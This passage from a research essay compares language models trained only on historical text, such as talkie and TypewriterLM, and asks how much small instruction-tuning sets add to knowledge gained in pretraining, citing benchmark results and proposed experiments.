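For the first round, the team made pairs of instructions and responses from old etiquette and letter-writing manuals, cookbooks, dictionaries, encyclopedias, and collections of poems and fables. These books are easy to convert because they have a regular structure. In a cookbook, for example, the name of a dish can become a request and its recipe the response. Hewitt and colleagues had already found that tuning the first OLMo on recipes or poems alone made it answer many general requests.

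Most of these books, or others like them, were probably in the pretraining corpus too. If so, the main thing this round added was the chat format, which makes it close to a clean test of the superficial alignment hypothesis. The team hasn't published the number of pairs or samples of the model's answers from this stage, and it doesn't explain who or what worded the instructions.

In the second round, talkie answered synthetic prompts that asked it to summarize documents, supply information or continue a conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers, and the team trained talkie on the judgments with direct preference optimization. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the standard form of this method minimizes

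−log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a fixed earlier copy, β sets the strength of the preference, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

talkie wrote both answers itself, so Claude contributed only the choice between them. If each judgment is a choice between two answers, it carries at most one bit of information. Thousands of such choices can still add up to a style, however. The 7-billion-weight version came out of this round answering in "listicles", a habit it is unlikely to have picked up from prose of the 1920s.

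Over this round, Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. The starting figure presumably describes the model after the first round, so it is the closest thing to a published result for the old books alone. The 2.0 is a poor score, but the untuned base model wasn't rated, so the books might have contributed a lot or almost nothing. The prompts also covered skills, such as summarizing, that a cookbook or a dictionary doesn't demonstrate.

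The third round trained talkie on selected conversations between itself and Claude Opus 4.6, which are modern chat transcripts, at least on Claude's side. In *Introducing talkie*, a blog post about the release, Willison (2026) concludes that the base model qualifies as trained only on out-of-copyright text but that the chat model isn't "entirely pure".

When Willison asked the finished model for an SVG (a modern file format) drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle, it replied that such a picture "was generated in 1860" and described the bird's posture. In *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, the tuned talkie appeared to struggle with fill-in-the-blank questions because of their complexity. But it beat the other open-weight models and GPT-4o at writing passages that might have appeared in a given historical context.

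### TypewriterLM's thousand examples

TypewriterLM comes closer than talkie to repeating the LIMA experiment on old text. It has 7.24 billion weights, and Luo and colleagues trained it for 2.59 passes over 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Books make up more than 99% of the corpus. Parliamentary debates, court proceedings and a collection of dialogues make up less than half a percent, although some of the books contain catechisms and other conversations.

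The researchers then built a tuning set modeled on LIMA's, with 1,000 single exchanges and 30 dialogues. To keep modern language out of the responses in the single exchanges, they accepted a response only if each of its words appeared in a source passage from before 1914 or on a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Claude Opus wrote the instructions for these responses, and people reviewed them.

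The rule restricts which words a response can use but not how they are arranged, and the researchers used a language model to choose the best of the candidate responses. A response could therefore still be organized like a modern assistant's. The modern instructions are probably a smaller problem, since response tuning worked fairly well without any instructions.

Luo and colleagues also tuned a second copy on 287,860 pairs. They asked both tuned copies, the base model, and talkie about historical events from before each model's cutoff. The table gives the share of answers that added any correct information and the share that also gave the right year.

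| Model | Tuning examples | Some correct information | Correct information and year |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, base | 0 | 6.1% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, LIMA-style | 1,030 | 20.5% | 3.6% |
| TypewriterLM, larger set | 287,860 | 20.3% | 6.2% |
| talkie, base | 0 | 8.8% | 2.9% |
| talkie, chat version | unknown | 53.3% | 34.5% |

Tuning on 1,030 examples more than tripled TypewriterLM's score on the easier measure. A set that small could hardly have taught the model about so many of the 576 events, so most of the knowledge must have come from pretraining. This supports premise 2 in a model for which premise 3 is very nearly true. talkie's gain is much larger, but its tuning included encyclopedia entries and conversations with Claude, which could have taught it some of the facts.

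Using 280 times as many examples didn't further improve results on the easier measure, though it did help with years. Like LIMA's, this curve is mostly flat after a thousand examples. It isn't a controlled learning curve, because the researchers trained for 15 passes over the small set and one over the large set, whose instructions also came from another model.

Luo and colleagues compared two tuned versions of TypewriterLM with GPT-1900, a historical model about half the size whose developer had tuned it on answers from modern models. They used the 376 AlpacaEval prompts that a model without modern knowledge could plausibly answer. The version tuned on 1,030 examples won 46.5% of comparisons, and the version tuned on the larger set won 42.0%. Each figure has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so tuning on the small set may have worked as well as GPT-1900's tuning. GPT-1900 isn't a high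 standard, however, since its base model got 36.7% on a set of easy school science questions, most of which have four options.

More tuning seems to have helped the models follow precise rules. On 263 suitable prompts from IFEval, the version tuned on 1,030 examples was significantly less accurate than talkie's chat version on all four measures, while the version tuned on the larger set was significantly less accurate on only one. All these models are weak at the task. talkie scored 22.6% on one measure, less than Vergara-Browne and colleagues' adapted model with random weights scored on the full test.

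TypewriterLM is therefore the closest published approach to S(ordinary text, 1,000) for a corpus without web forums. A thousand examples made it noticeably more responsive, but it was still a poor assistant. The experiment can't show whether a stronger model of the same kind would need more or fewer examples.

Tests in modern English also understate what such models can do. On the original HellaSwag, talkie's base model scores 49.8%, about the same as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with an eighth as many weights. When Luo and colleagues rewrote some of the questions in prose typical of around 1800, GPT-2 XL's score fell from 48.2% to 41.2%, while talkie's hardly changed. A fair comparison of assistants would need requests that suit both periods.

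### Ranke-4B, Mr. Chatterbox and smaller projects

Ranke-4B is a family of models that economic historians in Zurich and Cologne trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Comparing the models can show what a model learns from three more decades of text, but not the effect of chatbot text, because all the cutoffs are at least 75 years before chatbots.

Mr. Chatterbox was trained on British texts from 1837 to 1899 and has only 340 million weights. Its developer used modern models to create conversations for tuning, as Willison notes, so it has the same weakness as talkie's later rounds. It is also far less capable than talkie. In Luo and colleagues' test, it gave correct information with the right year for one of 492 events.

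*Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) describes training a model of this size on text from before 1900 for about $80. At that price, researchers could afford to train several models on an old corpus with known amounts of chatbot text added and compare the results, though a model this weak may not become a useful assistant whatever its data.

### What the twins could show

No one seems to have published a comparison of talkie and its twin after tuning both on the same small set of general requests. The nearest comparison is in programming. In *talkie-1930-coder*, the developer ricdomolm tuned both models on 100,000 records of a coding agent at work, then had them try to fix 446 real bugs in software projects. The twin fixed 5.75% and talkie fixed 4.48%, a difference about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

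The similar results are surprising for two such different corpora, but both scores are close to zero, which leaves little room for a difference. The tuning set was also about a hundred times the size of LIMA's and could have hidden a gap that existed before tuning. PulseAugur's *Vintage AI trained on 1930s data learns to code*, a machine-written summary of a Chinese news article, describes a smaller, poorly documented experiment in which talkie fixed one fault in a Python library after tuning on 250 examples. It gives no success rate and no result for the twin.

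talkie itself also shows some ability to pick up a new form from examples in a prompt. Levine and colleagues gave it a few Python programs and asked for new ones. Given 100 attempts at each problem, it solved a small share of them, all with one-line programs or slight changes to an example. In one case, it turned an encoding function into the matching decoder by replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. A URIAL-style prompt would test whether it can pick up an assistant's manner in the same way.

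Tuning talkie and its twin on sets of increasing size would give the learning curves missing from the comparison of 56 base models. If talkie did as well as its twin, that would show that a small tuning set can work without chatbot text or web forums in the pretraining data. If talkie did worse, the cause would be unclear, because the two models' pretraining data differ in subject matter, scanning errors and forum text as well as in chatbot text.

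Researchers could separate these causes by training a third model of the same design only on web pages that Common Crawl collected before ChatGPT's release, which is possible because FineWeb's snapshots are dated. A gap between this model and the existing twin would point to newer web text, of which chatbot answers are one part. A gap between it and talkie would point to the web in general or to the scanning errors.

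A larger talkie would make the comparison more informative. Levine and colleagues planned to release a model at GPT-3's level in the summer of 2026, but they don't seem to have done so. *Time Machine Experiments* (September 2026) still lists the 13-billion-weight talkie among the largest models of its kind. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text. LLaMA 65B was trained on 1.4 trillion, so researchers may eventually be able to repeat LIMA at close to its original scale on text that almost entirely predates the web.
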